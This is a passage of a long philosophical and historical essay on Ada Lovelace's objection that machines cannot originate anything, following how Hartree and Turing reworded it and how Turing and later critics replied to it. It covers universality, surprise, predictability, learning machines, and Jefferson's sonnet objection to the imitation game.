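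Hartree's considered position was therefore milder than his letter. He thought the machines built so far did what people had instructed them to do, but that a machine able to learn might be an exception. Turing quoted the whole qualification in 1950 and said he was "in thorough agreement" with it. They still differed over what such a machine would require, since Hartree wrote of constructing equipment and Turing thought a suitable program would be enough.

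Turing took Hartree to be describing the evidence Lovelace had in the 1840s, but this reading is a little doubtful. Hartree had just mentioned "recent developments", so by "the time" he could equally have meant the 1940s. In that case he was saying that the new electronic computers did not seem able to learn either, and Turing was agreeing with a weaker statement than Hartree had made.

Turing turned the remark into an objection by listing it in his paper as the sixth of nine arguments against thinking machines. Lovelace had not been arguing against anyone who believed in such machines.

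Lovelace wrote that the Engine has "no pretensions whatever" to originate anything, but Turing left out "whatever" when quoting her. The word is also missing from Hartree's book as Gonçalves quotes it, so Turing may have copied the sentence from there. The omission makes her sound slightly less emphatic but does not affect the argument.

Turing also stopped quoting too early, leaving out Lovelace's remark about anticipating analytical truths, which Mind Matters (2020) prints with the rest of the passage. Without that remark, a reader has to guess what she thought the Engine could not do.

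In his bibliography, Turing dated the Notes to 1842, a year earlier than *An Enchantress of Number?* does. The mistake could mislead anyone tracing the order of the texts, but it doesn't affect his reasoning.

The word "only" matters much more. Turing himself put it into the objection. Five pages later, late in the paper, he mentioned the opinion that a machine "can only do what we know how to order it to do", and added a footnote observing that Lovelace's statement "does not contain the word 'only'". He had evidently noticed the difference, but he did not explain it until the following year.

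### Three radio talks in 1951

In May and June 1951 the BBC broadcast five talks about computers on the Third Programme, its most intellectual radio service. Hartree spoke on 5 May, the Manchester mathematician Max Newman on 8 May and Turing on 15 May. No recordings survive, but Jones found the BBC's transcripts. Each of the three men took a different view of Lovelace's remark.

Hartree explained that the newer machines stored numbers and instructions in the same form, so a program could modify its own instructions while running. He warned listeners not to conclude that the machine was thinking for itself. Programmers also had to think out the instructions that modified other instructions, and the machine carried out all of them "literally and blindly". He said that even if a computer played chess, his version of Lovelace's words would still apply: "the machine can only do what we know how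 to order it to ...".

Newman agreed that there was nothing mysterious about a computer's obedience. He said it follows its instructions as a train follows the points, going to Crewe if they are set one way and to Macclesfield if they are set the other. But he thought people should treat the remark "with some reserve". A fairly short program could lead to operations so complex that its author could not predict their course. It was also not obvious that anyone could discover a routine to obtain the results of such a program. If Newman was right, people might find by accident that a machine could do something they would not have known how to instruct it to do.

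The typescript of Turing's talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, is *AMT/B/5* in the Turing Digital Archive and includes handwritten notes. This time, Turing included the word "whatever" when he quoted Lovelace. He said she described very well how people actually used computers. A mathematician planned the whole procedure in advance, as if planning a military operation, and was happiest when there was least doubt about what would happen. Under these conditions, Turing thought it fair to say that the machine originated nothing.

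Turing therefore agreed with Lovelace's remark "as far as it goes". He thought it was true of how people used computers, but not of how they could use them. Jones writes that Turing rejected the remark, "or at any rate rejected what it is usually taken to imply", and only the qualified version is accurate.

In the talk, Turing also gave an opinion missing from the 1947 lecture, about when a machine originates something. He said that if a program led a machine to do something interesting that we had not anticipated, he would be inclined to say that the machine had originated it. He preferred this to saying that the behaviour was implicit in the program and that the originality was entirely ours. But a result can be interesting and unanticipated without the machine having originated it, because the patterns in a kaleidoscope are often both. Turing came closer to a real difference between a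 kaleidoscope and a thinking machine when he said that programming a machine to think should resemble teaching, though he admitted that very little research had been done on how to do it.

### What "only" adds

| Year and speaker | Subject | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1843, Lovelace | The Analytical Engine | "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform" |
| 1946, Hartree | "These machines" | "can only do precisely what they are instructed to do" |
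| 1950, Turing, restating Lovelace | "The machine" | "can only do what we tell it to do" |
| 1951, Hartree, quoting Lovelace | "The machine" | "can only do what we know how to order it to perform" |

By 1951 Hartree had replaced the Analytical Engine with "the machine" in what he presented as Lovelace's own words. Turing made the same substitution when he returned to the remark later in his talk. A listener who had never read the Notes would have assumed that Lovelace was writing about machines in general.

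Adding "only" reverses the statement. Lovelace wrote that if people know how to order something, the Engine can do it. With "only", the statement becomes that if the Engine can do something, people know how to order it. Either could be true without the other. Her version allows for the Engine also doing things that nobody knows how to order.

A critic of thinking machines needs the version with "only", since the original sentence says what the Engine can do without setting a limit. Lovelace had just denied that the Engine originates anything, and Turing admitted in 1951 that the rest of the passage makes it tempting to add the word. Hartree's version is a reasonable interpretation of her whole paragraph, but he presented it as a quotation.

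Turing then accepted that a machine can do only what we order it to do, because anything else would be a mechanical fault, but he denied that it can do only what we *know how* to order it to do. We may give a machine orders with no idea what the consequences will be, just as a person can plant a seed without understanding how it germinates.

This is convincing if knowing how to order something means foreseeing what will happen. But Lovelace expected the Engine to produce results nobody had foreseen, so she can't have meant that. If she meant only that people must know the steps, the seed is a poor counterexample, because the gardener knows how to plant it.

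The self-altering machine of 1947 is a harder case for Lovelace, since it would eventually follow steps that nobody had written. Hartree would answer that people wrote the rules for changing the steps. That may be true, but it weakens the objection. If knowing how to start a process counts as knowing how to order everything it produces, Lovelace's limit no longer excludes anything a programmed machine might do, including thinking.

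## Turing's replies to Lovelace in 1950: universality, surprise and learning

Turing dealt with Lady Lovelace's objection twice in his 1950 paper. In his list of nine objections, he gave a short argument about universal machines and then reported that computers often took him by surprise. Near the end, he returned to her objection and proposed building a machine that could learn as a child does.

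### The argument from universality

Turing accepted that Lovelace had no evidence of a machine that could think for itself or learn from experience. But he thought the Analytical Engine might "in a sense" have had this ability anyway. His argument has five steps, the last of which he left unstated:

1. Suppose that some discrete-state machine can think for itself.
2. A universal machine with enough storage, enough speed and the right program can imitate any discrete-state machine.
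3. The Analytical Engine was a universal machine.
4. So the Engine, with enough storage and speed, could have imitated the machine that thinks for itself.
5. Whatever imitates such a machine can, in a sense, think for itself too.

A discrete-state machine jumps from one definite state to another. Turing remarked that, strictly speaking, no such machines exist, because everything really moves continuously, but one can usually treat a light switch as either on or off. His example was a wheel that clicks round a third of a turn every second unless someone holds it with a lever. A lamp lights when the wheel is in the third position.

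| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lever off | Go to 2 | Go to 3 | Go to 1 |
| Lever on | Stay at 1 | Stay at 2 | Stay at 3 |
| Lamp | Dark | Dark | Lit |

Suppose the wheel starts in position 1, and someone leaves the lever off for two seconds, holds it for one second and then lets go. The wheel moves to 2, then to 3, stays at 3 and returns to 1. At these four steps the lamp is dark, lit, lit and dark.

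A computer can imitate this with one stored number. It starts with 1 and checks the lever every second. If the lever is off, it adds 1 to the number, or resets it to 1 if it was 3. It lights its own lamp whenever the number is 3. Given the same movements of the lever, the two lamps will always light at the same times.

The method works for much larger machines. The wheel has three states, and Turing put the number for the Manchester computer at about 10^50,000, but a second computer with enough storage could still work out each state from the one before. The Engine could have done the same, even though its orders were on cards. The cards would describe how to look up entries in a table, and the store would hold the table as numbers. Turing estimated that the Engine would have run about a hundred times slower than the Manchester machine.

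This is formal evidence. It shows what follows from the descriptions of certain machines and can be checked without building anything. It can't show that any machine thinks for itself, because its first step assumes that one does. It does establish that either both the Engine and electronic computers can originate something or neither can. If a modern computer can, being made of brass would not have stopped the Engine from doing so.

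A critic can reverse the argument and use universality to extend Lovelace's remark from the one design she wrote about to all computers, which a reader in 1843 had no good way of doing. If the Engine could never originate anything, however large its store and whatever its program, then no other discrete-state machine can either.

### What an imitation has in common with the original

The unstated fifth step holds for some properties and fails for others. The computer that imitates the wheel reproduces the order of the states, the effect of the lever and the timing of the lamp, but no part of it turns through 120 degrees. A computer that imitates an adding machine also adds, but one that imitates a coffee machine does not make coffee.

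Turing was discussing the abilities that Hartree had mentioned. One of these, learning by conditioned reflex, is like adding, because a machine that imitates it exactly also does it. If a machine's responses change with experience, the responses of an exact imitation will change in the same way. Turing's argument therefore works for this ability.

This argument is less secure when applied to originating. If originating a result means reaching it by the right sort of process, an imitation that goes through corresponding steps should qualify. But originating may also depend on where the result came from. A perfect forgery matches the original painting in every brushstroke but is still not the original. Suppose a machine spends ten years learning to compose, and an engineer then copies its final state into a second computer. Given the same inputs, both will then write the same tunes, but a critic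 could fairly say that the second computer got its style from the first.

In *The Annotation Game*, Harnad (2008) objects that Turing's opening question blurs doing what thinkers can do, which an observer can check, with thinking, which is an internal state. This objection is strongest against a machine that only matches outputs. But the computer that imitates the wheel also has an internal state for each of the wheel's positions. In 1978, Block took up the question of whether matching internal states would be enough for a mind.

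The argument also does not extend from people to machines. Turing said that the nervous system is certainly not a discrete-state machine, so a person who originates something is not an example of what the first step supposes. He needed a looser kind of imitation for brains, and illustrated it with the differential analyser, a calculating machine whose parts move continuously. A digital computer could not predict exactly what the analyser would print when asked for π. But it could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with suitable probabilities (0.55 for 3.14, for example), and an interrogator would find it very hard to tell the computer from the analyser.

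The imitation reproduces the sort of answer the analyser gives but none of the way it works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* points out that people who believe only a continuous machine can think will not be persuaded by it. They will conclude that the imitation game is a bad test. Turing nevertheless argued in his 1951 talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, that if any machine deserves to be called a brain, so does any digital computer. His argument again relies on the unstated assumption that an imitation deserves the same name as the thing it imitates.

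### "Never do anything really new"

Turing next considered two variants of the objection. The first is that a machine can "never do anything really new". He said one could parry this "for a moment" with the proverb that there is nothing new under the sun. He then asked who could be certain that their own original work was not the growth of a seed planted by teaching, or the effect of following well-known general principles.

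The reply challenges the critic's standard. If a new idea must owe nothing to teaching or known principles, people may never have one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar comparison with biology. A program restricts what a computer can do, but genes also restrict what a person can do, and it is hard to say whether the two kinds of restriction would still differ if the program were complex enough.

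To answer Turing's question, a critic has to find a sense of "new" in which people can do something new and machines cannot. But the question gives no reason to think that machines do anything new, and Turing's phrase "for a moment" suggests that he knew this.

### "Take us by surprise"

Turing thought the objection was better put as the claim that a machine can never "take us by surprise", because he could answer that directly. He replied that machines surprised him "with great frequency". For instance, he would assume that two points in a circuit had the same voltage, forget the assumption, and be surprised by the result of the experiment.

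Turing's reply is hard to fault as a refutation of the claim that machines never surprise anyone, since he reported that they surprised him. But he also explained that he calculated in a "hurried, slipshod fashion", so the surprises came from his own mistakes. Such surprises are evidence about the person's arithmetic, as when a restaurant bill surprises a diner who has added it up wrong.

Turing expected the critic to answer that such surprises result from a creative mental act by the observer and reflect no credit on the machine. He replied that this leads back to the argument from consciousness, which he had already dealt with. He added that appreciating a surprise takes as much of a creative act whether the surprise comes from "a man, a book, a machine or anything else".

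The second point is correct. A critic cannot dismiss a surprise merely because the observer had to notice it, since by that reasoning no person would deserve credit for surprising anyone either. But Turing's list includes a book, which may surprise its reader on every page, and the credit for that belongs to its author. Someone who agrees with Lovelace can put the Engine in the same category as the book and admit that it is full of surprises without giving up her objection.

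Selmer Bringsjord and two colleagues were much harsher in 2001, calling Turing's reply "mysterious" at best and "incompetent" at worst, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. They argued that computers do things nobody intended because people are careless or not clever enough, or because the hardware fails, and that none of this counts as originating. The encyclopedia replies that people originate something almost every time they talk, since they produce new sentences that suit the occasion, and that Bringsjord and his colleagues had not shown that a computer can't do the same. Chatbots now do this routinely. By that standard machines can originate things, but most people who quote Lovelace mean something more demanding.

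The example of the thunderstorm and the forecaster showed that a thing can surprise people without originating anything. Delacroix (2021) argues in *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality* that surprise is not necessary for originating either. A friend's original theorem may not surprise anyone who knows how good the friend is at mathematics. Delacroix adds that Lovelace's Notes never refer to surprise.

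Delacroix also separates trivial surprises, which come from people's limited ability to store and process information, from those that make people revise their understanding of something. Turing's surprises about voltages are of the trivial kind. The other kind is better evidence that something important has happened, but the observer may still be the one who does the revising. Delacroix makes this point about the Go experts who changed their strategic assumptions after an unexpected move by the program AlphaGo.

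### The fallacy about consequences

Turing believed that people deny machines can surprise us because they assume that anyone who learns a fact immediately sees all its consequences. He thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to this fallacy. He called the assumption false, though very useful in many circumstances.

A puzzle from later in his paper shows that it is false. The task is to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Anyone who can add and multiply understands the conditions at once, and only one number meets them. But most readers won't see that it is 81 until they have tried some numbers.

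Turing wrote that this fallacy leads people to assume there is no virtue in merely working out consequences. He was right to reject that assumption, because if everyone knew the consequences of the axioms of arithmetic as soon as they learned the axioms, mathematicians would have nothing to do. A machine's results can therefore be valuable and previously unknown even though its program determines them.

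Lovelace had not committed the fallacy, however. She thought the Engine might be most valuable for working out what astronomers could not calculate reliably by hand. The value of working out a result also doesn't settle who originated it. The people who did the additions for de Prony's tables worked out thousands of values that nobody had known, and nobody called them the originators of the tables. Turing's point about the fallacy defeats the argument that a machine adds nothing because its results were all in the program, but it does not show that a result is the machine's own.

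### Determined and predictable

The same confusion affects arguments about free and mechanical behaviour. A machine's behaviour is determined if its present state and inputs fix what it does next. It is predictable if someone can work out beforehand what the machine will do. The wheel's behaviour is both, but a machine's behaviour can easily be determined without being predictable.

Turing contrasted his machines with the universe as the mathematician Laplace had imagined it, in which someone who knew everything about every particle at one moment could predict the entire future. Small errors in that knowledge would ruin the prediction. Turing wrote that moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. Discrete-state machines do not magnify errors in this way, so their behaviour is more practical to predict, provided that the person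 predicting it has the machine's table and enough time.

Someone without the table may have no chance of predicting what the machine will do. Turing had put a small program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from these outputs to predict the output for any untried number. There are roughly 10¹⁶ such numbers, so trying them all at two seconds each would take about 600 million years.

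Turing used this program against people who argue that humans cannot be machines because no one has found laws that govern all human behaviour. An observer could study the Manchester program for a thousand years without finding its rule, even though it had one. Maguire, Moser and Maguire (2015), in *A clarification on Turing's test and its implications for machine intelligence*, draw the related conclusion that in practice nobody can decide a function's properties from its behaviour. They think Turing probably knew this.

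The example counts just as much against treating unpredictability as a sign of originality. Observers could not predict the program's replies, but Turing had written it and could have worked out any of them by hand. Randomness does not support this view either. Turing described computers with a random element, which might throw a die and store the result. He said an observer could not normally tell such a machine from one that took its choices from the digits of π, and he would not say that the random machine had free will.

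Having the program does not always make prediction possible. Turing had proved in the 1930s that no machine can answer every question about what machines will do, and in 1950 he gave the example of whether a particular machine will ever answer "Yes". Suppose that a program, the predictor, could always answer this question correctly. Someone could then write a contrary program that gives its own description to the predictor, prints "Yes" if the predictor answers that it never will, and never prints "Yes" if the predictor answers that it will. The predictor is wrong either way, so no such predictor can exist.

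This result applies only to machines with unlimited storage. A machine with a fixed number of states and no new input must eventually return to an earlier state, and after that it can only repeat itself, so someone could in principle settle the question by watching for long enough. With 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ states, this would take too long in practice. The result also concerns what a program will *ever* do, and not what it will do within a set time. Anyone with a copy of the Manchester program can find out what it will reply in two seconds by running it.

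### Abramson's condition on thinking

In *Turing's Responses to Two Objections* (2008), the philosopher Darren Abramson argues that Turing's interest in learning machines belongs with Lovelace's objection, not with the objection from mathematical logic. He also argues that Turing's replies contain a substantive thesis about the mind that earlier readers had missed, which he calls the epistemic-limitation condition. In the 2008 wording that Delacroix quotes, a machine satisfies this condition by performing "in ways unforeseen by its creator" or by someone with the same resources.

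Abramson (2011), in *Descartes' influence on Turing*, states the condition more strongly. For a computer to think, its behaviour must be unpredictable even to someone who has access to its program. To show why ignorance of the program is not enough, he imagines a programmer who used to be a composer. She writes a clever algorithm that produces the symphonies she once composed, tells nobody how it works, and dies as the computer is switched on. No one alive can predict the music, but it would be absurd to say the computer originated it.

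On this interpretation, Turing took success in the imitation game to be sufficient for thinking and unpredictability to be necessary, so he did not think that behaviour was all that mattered. Abramson reconciles the two conditions by suggesting that Turing guessed that any machine good enough to pass the test would in fact be unpredictable. If this interpretation is right, Turing was closer to Block than people usually suppose, because he also cared about how a machine produced its replies.

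The composer case is convincing, but the textual evidence for the condition is weaker. One of Abramson's main quotations is Turing's 1951 remark about crediting a machine with interesting results that nobody had anticipated. Turing there makes being unanticipated part of a *sufficient* condition for originating, which doesn't imply that a machine must be unpredictable in order to think. Abramson also quotes a 1952 radio discussion in which Turing said that one "might be tempted" to define thinking as the mental processes we don't understand. Turing put this tentatively, and went on to say what would follow "if this is right".

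The condition also makes thinking depend on what other people happen to know. Suppose a program searches for whole numbers that would disprove Fermat's last theorem and prints "Yes" if it finds any. Until Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s, nobody knew whether the program would ever print anything. We now know it never will, though the program has not changed. It would be strange if a machine could stop meeting a requirement for thinking because someone proved a theorem.

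Abramson uses Turing's theorem to argue that some computers will always be unpredictable, even to people who know how they work. But the theorem shows that no single method can predict the behaviour of every program. It does not identify a particular program whose behaviour nobody could work out, and it has nothing to do with whether a program is doing anything intelligent.

Other critics think that the whole approach misses Lovelace's point. Delacroix observes that an attentive mother may find her toddler's behaviour impossible to anticipate and still not think the toddler original. In the 2013 essay *Lady Lovelace and the Autonomy of Machines*, the objection concerns whether machines depend on their designers, not whether anyone can foresee what they do. This is right, because grown-up children speak for themselves even though their parents can often predict exactly what they will say.

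### The piano string and the atomic pile

When Turing returned to Lovelace's objection, he admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views. He suggested that a machine might respond for a while to an idea someone "injects" into it and then go quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer, or that it might be like an atomic pile.

In an atomic pile, a neutron entering from outside releases more neutrons. If each neutron leads on average to 0.8 others, the process dies away after about five neutrons in all, counting the first. If each leads to 1.2 others, the twentieth generation will have about 38, and the number will keep growing. Turing called the first kind of pile sub-critical and the second super-critical. He thought that most human minds are sub-critical, because an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply, but that in a few minds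 one idea may grow into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be super-critical.

The comparison is useful because it makes the objection a matter of degree. Lovelace's Engine stops when it has finished its calculation. The reaction in an atomic pile that is too small also dies out, but adding enough of the same material keeps it going. Larger machines might therefore behave very differently from the ones people had seen.

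However, it doesn't address whose ideas they would be. A program that prints one digit of π after another never stops producing output, but that output shows no sign of being a theory. Turing's picture depends on each new idea being a fresh contribution, which the critic denies.

Turing then compared the mind to an onion. People explain one of its operations mechanically, decide that the operation was only a skin covering the real mind, and strip it off. They then find another skin. If they eventually reach a skin with nothing inside, the whole mind is mechanical. Turing gave no reason to think that they will.

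Turing called these two passages, on the pile and the onion, "recitations tending to produce belief", and did not present them as convincing arguments. Robin Gandy, a logician and friend of Turing's, similarly recalled that the whole paper was meant less as a penetrating contribution to philosophy than as propaganda, and that Turing read parts of it aloud to him with a smile and sometimes a giggle. Copeland prints this recollection in his introduction to the paper. Turing wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century and trying the experiment.

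### The child machine

Turing's last reply was a plan for building a machine that could play the imitation game well. He guessed that it would need about 10⁹ binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and calculated that sixty people working at that rate might finish the job in fifty years if they discarded nothing. A faster method seemed desirable to him.

Turing proposed writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that the program would be short. The experimenter would try one child machine, see how well it learned, then try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of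 a weakness can think of a change that will help.

Part of the teaching would use rewards and punishments. Turing defined them without mentioning feelings. A punishment signal makes the events just before it unlikely to happen again, and a reward signal makes them more likely. He had tried this on one machine, probably his paper machine of 1948, but did not consider the experiment a real success.

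Turing also saw that rewards and punishments convey little information. Each carries at most one bit, so twenty of them can distinguish at most about a million possibilities. In his example, a child who had to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would take many blows before finishing. Turing therefore wanted a second, "unemotional" channel through which the teacher could give the machine orders in a symbolic language. A machine that accepted everything the teacher said as true would, when told to do its homework, conclude that it should and start.

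This matters for the objection because rewards and punishments alone cannot convey every detail of what the machine comes to do. The rest must come from its first program, its other experience or chance. But the second channel is a way of giving orders, so a machine educated mostly through it would be doing what people told it to do in an unusually literal sense.

Turing expected a learning machine's teacher to be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it, even when able to predict some of its behaviour. In ordinary computing, the programmer tries to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Given this contrast, Turing wrote, the view that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do "appears strange".

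A teacher's ignorance of how the machine works can't be the whole answer to Lovelace. Turing added that most of the programs people could put into a machine would make it behave in ways that seemed senseless or completely random. He supposed that intelligent behaviour departs slightly from the discipline of ordinary computation without becoming random or going round in pointless loops. A teacher who doesn't understand the machine therefore has to judge from its behaviour whether the result is intelligence or gibberish.

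### Fixed rules and changing ones

Turing acknowledged that learning machines can seem paradoxical, because a machine's rules are supposed to describe how it will react whatever happens to it, yet learning seems to change them. He answered that the basic rules stay the same, and that the rules which change are "of a rather less pretentious kind, claiming only an ephemeral validity". He suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States, which can stay the same while Congress passes and repeals laws every year.

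Suppose, for example, that a very small machine detects either a high bell or a low bell and responds by pressing a left or right lever. Its store contains two entries, which at first read "high bell: left" and "low bell: left". Its fixed rule is to press the lever named in the entry for that bell and, if a punishment follows, to change that entry to the other lever. When the teacher punishes it for pressing left at the low bell, the second entry changes to "right", and the machine presses right at the low bell from then on.

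The fixed rule does not change during the lesson, but afterward the machine follows an instruction that its programmer did not write. A teacher with the opposite preferences would have produced the opposite habits from the same program. The machine is still a discrete-state machine like the wheel. Its two entries have four possible combinations, and a complete table would show how each bell and each punishment moves the machine from one to another. Such a table can describe learning, so a universal machine can imitate a machine that learns.

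### Whether learning only moves the order up a level

*Lady Lovelace and the Autonomy of Machines* presents the objection in three steps: machines can only do what we order them to do, so everything they do derives entirely from human orders, so they are not autonomous. A learning machine challenges the word "entirely". A critic can try to defend it by replying that people ordered the machine to learn.

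The critic is right in the case of the two bells. One person wrote the rule for changing the entries, and another decided what the entries should finally be. The machine was still carrying out an order, but the order came from the teacher instead of the programmer. Turing later described arranging a machine's experiences to reach an intended result as a form of cheating.

Teachers do not always know the result they want, however. Turing described learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher "or some other criterion", and he introduced the puzzle about the digits to illustrate such a search. Whoever sets the puzzle supplies a test for the answer without supplying the answer. (Turing recommended guessing at random when a problem has many solutions, as he thought learning would. His puzzle has only one. Counting up from 51 finds it on the 31st try, while random guessing would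 take about 149 tries on average.)

Experience can also come from something other than a teacher. If the bells signalled the weather and a wet floor served as the punishment, the final entries would depend on facts that neither the programmer nor anyone else had put in. People would have ordered the machine to adapt, but the world would determine what it adapted to, so it would be false that everything the machine does derives from human orders.

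This still doesn't make the result the machine's own. A barometer's reading comes from the weather rather than from the barometer's maker, but the barometer doesn't originate it. A machine might likewise pass on what it got from its surroundings, just as a music box passes on what it got from its maker. To originate something in the stronger sense, the machine would have to add something of its own to what it received.

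Delacroix thinks that the kind of learning Turing describes is not enough for a machine to originate something. It gives the machine operational autonomy, the sort a pupil has after mastering long division, but creative autonomy requires the ability to question and change the rules one has been given. Delacroix adds that an originator must also interpret other people's expectations, so as to challenge them and still be understood, and that the result must have some future.

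The demand about rules is reasonable if it covers only the ephemeral ones, which a learning machine can change. If it also covers the fixed rules, people would have trouble meeting it, since nobody chooses how experience alters the brain. The demand for a future seems too strong, because a mathematician who proves a theorem, tells no one and burns the paper has still originated the proof. Delacroix's point about interpretation is harder to dismiss, because Turing's child machine only has to satisfy its teacher, and his plan does not explain how it would come to care about challenging anybody.

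Some critics would deny that a machine was independent however much it learned. *Lady Lovelace and the Autonomy of Machines* traces the objection to the view that anything people make depends by its nature on the minds of its makers. Someone with this view can grant that a machine might one day do everything a person does, and might even understand, but still deny that it would do any of this independently. The essay attributes the view to Lovelace and argues that Turing's reply gives good reason to reject it. Estrada (2014), in *Rethinking machines*, also rejects it, and argues that some machines are best understood as independent participants in social life.

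Lovelace probably did not hold so general a view, since she was writing about one engine and expected experience with the real machine to settle how far its powers went. But the view explains why some people find Turing's learning machines irrelevant. If nothing made by people can originate anything, then how a machine works and what it learns don't matter, and no experiment with a child machine could count against the objection.

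## What conversation can show about a mind

Turing wanted his child machine to become a good player of the imitation game, in which an interrogator sees only typed answers. Geoffrey Jefferson had rejected that kind of evidence in a lecture in June 1949, sixteen months before Turing's paper appeared.

### Jefferson's sonnet

Jefferson published the lecture, *The mind of mechanical man*, in the *British Medical Journal*. In the passage Turing quoted, Jefferson required a machine to write its sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt", not by combining symbols at random, and to know that it had written it. He added that no mechanism could be warmed by flattery or made miserable by its mistakes, though it might signal such feelings artificially, which he called "an easy contrivance".

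Jefferson's condition was that a machine write its poem from feeling. Two machines could print the same sonnet when only one had met this condition, so no poem, however good, could settle the matter by itself. Jefferson also mentioned only two possible causes of a poem, feeling and chance. Neither explains why a program rejects a word that spoils the metre and tries another, which human poets also spend much of their time doing.

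### The polite convention

Turing took Jefferson to be denying that the imitation game was a valid test. In the most extreme form of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. The machine could describe its feelings, but nobody would be justified in taking any notice. Turing pointed out that applying the same standard to people leads to solipsism, the view that a person can be sure only of his own mind. Two people who held this view would each believe that he thinks and the other does not. Instead of arguing about this forever, people usually adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

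This is a good reply to anyone who demands certainty. Jefferson presumably believed that his patients had feelings, although he could not feel them himself. He therefore accepted evidence that fell short of certainty, and he owed an explanation of why a machine could not supply it.

Critics can explain why they treat people and machines differently without becoming solipsists, however. Other people resemble the critic in much more than their conversation. They have the same kind of brain, and they learned the word "toothache" partly by having toothaches. A machine might share only the conversation, so critics can consistently follow Turing's polite convention of assuming that other people think without extending it to the machine. The weakness of this answer is that each of us knows of only one brain that comes with feelings, our own, and one case is too few to tell which resemblances matter.

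### An oral examination

Turing doubted that Jefferson was a solipsist and thought he would probably accept the game as a test. Examiners already used a version of the game, with only one candidate, to find out whether a student understood something or had "learnt it parrot fashion". Turing imagined such an examination for the machine that wrote the sonnet.

The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line. The machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner says that "a winter's day" would scan, but the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner then gets the machine to agree that Mr Pickwick reminds it of Christmas, and points out that Christmas is a winter's day. The machine answers that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas.

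A student who gave the answers in Turing's imagined examination on a sonnet would get credit for understanding the line under discussion. Turing thought Jefferson would not call a machine "an easy contrivance" if its answers were just as good over a long examination, and Turing was surely right. A machine that played a recording of a sonnet would fail at the first question, because the examiner chooses each question in light of the last answer.

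The examination is much weaker evidence of feeling than of thought. All the answers are about metre, the meanings of words and what people like to hear, and someone could give them without being moved by the poem. Jefferson had asked for both thought and emotion, but Turing's example addresses only thought. Turing admitted that there was a mystery about consciousness, but he did not think anyone had to solve it before answering whether machines can think.

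### Disabilities and surprises

Turing also listed claims that a machine will never do certain things, such as have a sense of humour, fall in love, enjoy strawberries and cream or learn from experience. He thought people who made these claims were mostly generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly and each useful for only one narrow purpose.

When people claim that no machine can do a particular thing, Turing added, they are often making the argument from consciousness in disguise. Showing that a machine can do it, and explaining how, rarely impresses the critic, who regards any mechanical method as "really rather base". Suppose the critic says that no machine has a sense of humour, and an engineer builds one that makes good jokes and laughs at other people's. If the critic answers that it doesn't find anything funny, the complaint was always about conscious experience,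 and better jokes won't answer it. Turing was right to say only "often", because a machine that learns from experience does refute the claim that no machine can.

Turing's list of things machines supposedly cannot do also includes "do something really new", with a page reference to his discussion of Lovelace. He treated this objection, too, as a form of the argument from consciousness. A critic who attributes Turing's surprise at a machine's result to Turing's own creative act has already admitted that the machine produced the result, so the critic must think the machine lacks something else. Turing assumed that this was consciousness. But the critic may mean only that the result came from a programmer, and that objection would apply even to a conscious machine.

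### The rules of the game

Turing first described the imitation game with three people. An interrogator in a separate room questions a man and a woman, known only as X and Y, and has to say which is which. The man tries to cause a mistake. Asked about his hair, for example, he might reply that the longest strands are about nine inches. The woman tries to help the interrogator, probably by telling the truth, but insisting that she is the woman is no use because the man can say the same. They type their answers so that the interrogator can't hear their voices. Turing then asks whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

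Copeland, in his introduction to Turing's paper, thinks it unlikely that the machine has to pass for a woman, as some readers have concluded, because Turing later gave the other part to a man and said in 1952 that the machine had to pretend to be a man. On Copeland's reading, the game between the man and the woman sets the score that the machine must match. If men fool the interrogator in 30 games out of 100, a machine that also does so in 30 has matched them.

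Typing also keeps the machine's body out of the contest, since Turing saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial flesh. The questions can still be about almost anything. In one of his examples, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 and, after about 30 seconds, gets the answer 105,621. The correct answer is 105,721. Turing explained later in the paper that a machine would make mistakes on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine.

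Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers with a storage of about 10⁹ binary digits, half his figure for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, would play the imitation game well. An average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?* that these numbers belong to his forecast and not to his criterion, though people often treat them as the pass mark. Turing also expected that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

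### A definition, a condition or a new question

Turing presented the game as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?", not as a definition of thinking. He considered starting with definitions of "machine" and "think" but decided against it, because a definition based on ordinary usage would turn the question into an opinion poll. He called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

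Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with the imitation game, but he did not abandon the question entirely. He admitted that people would disagree about whether the substitution was appropriate, and he called the game "our criterion for 'thinking'". He also conceded that a machine might lose because it thought so differently from a person. He considered this a very strong objection, but said it need not trouble anyone if a machine did play well. That reply makes sense only if playing well is sufficient but not necessary for thinking.

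Turing's text supports two of the three readings, that he proposed a new question and that he treated a good performance as sufficient for a "yes" to the old one. Copeland adds that Turing said in 1952 that he was not trying to define thinking. Block acknowledges that Turing replaced the question and was willing to settle for a sufficient condition, yet he still refers to "Turing's definition of intelligence". The difference matters because one imaginable machine that passes without thinking would refute a definition, but a practical criterion could still hold if nobody could ever build the machine.

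### ELIZA

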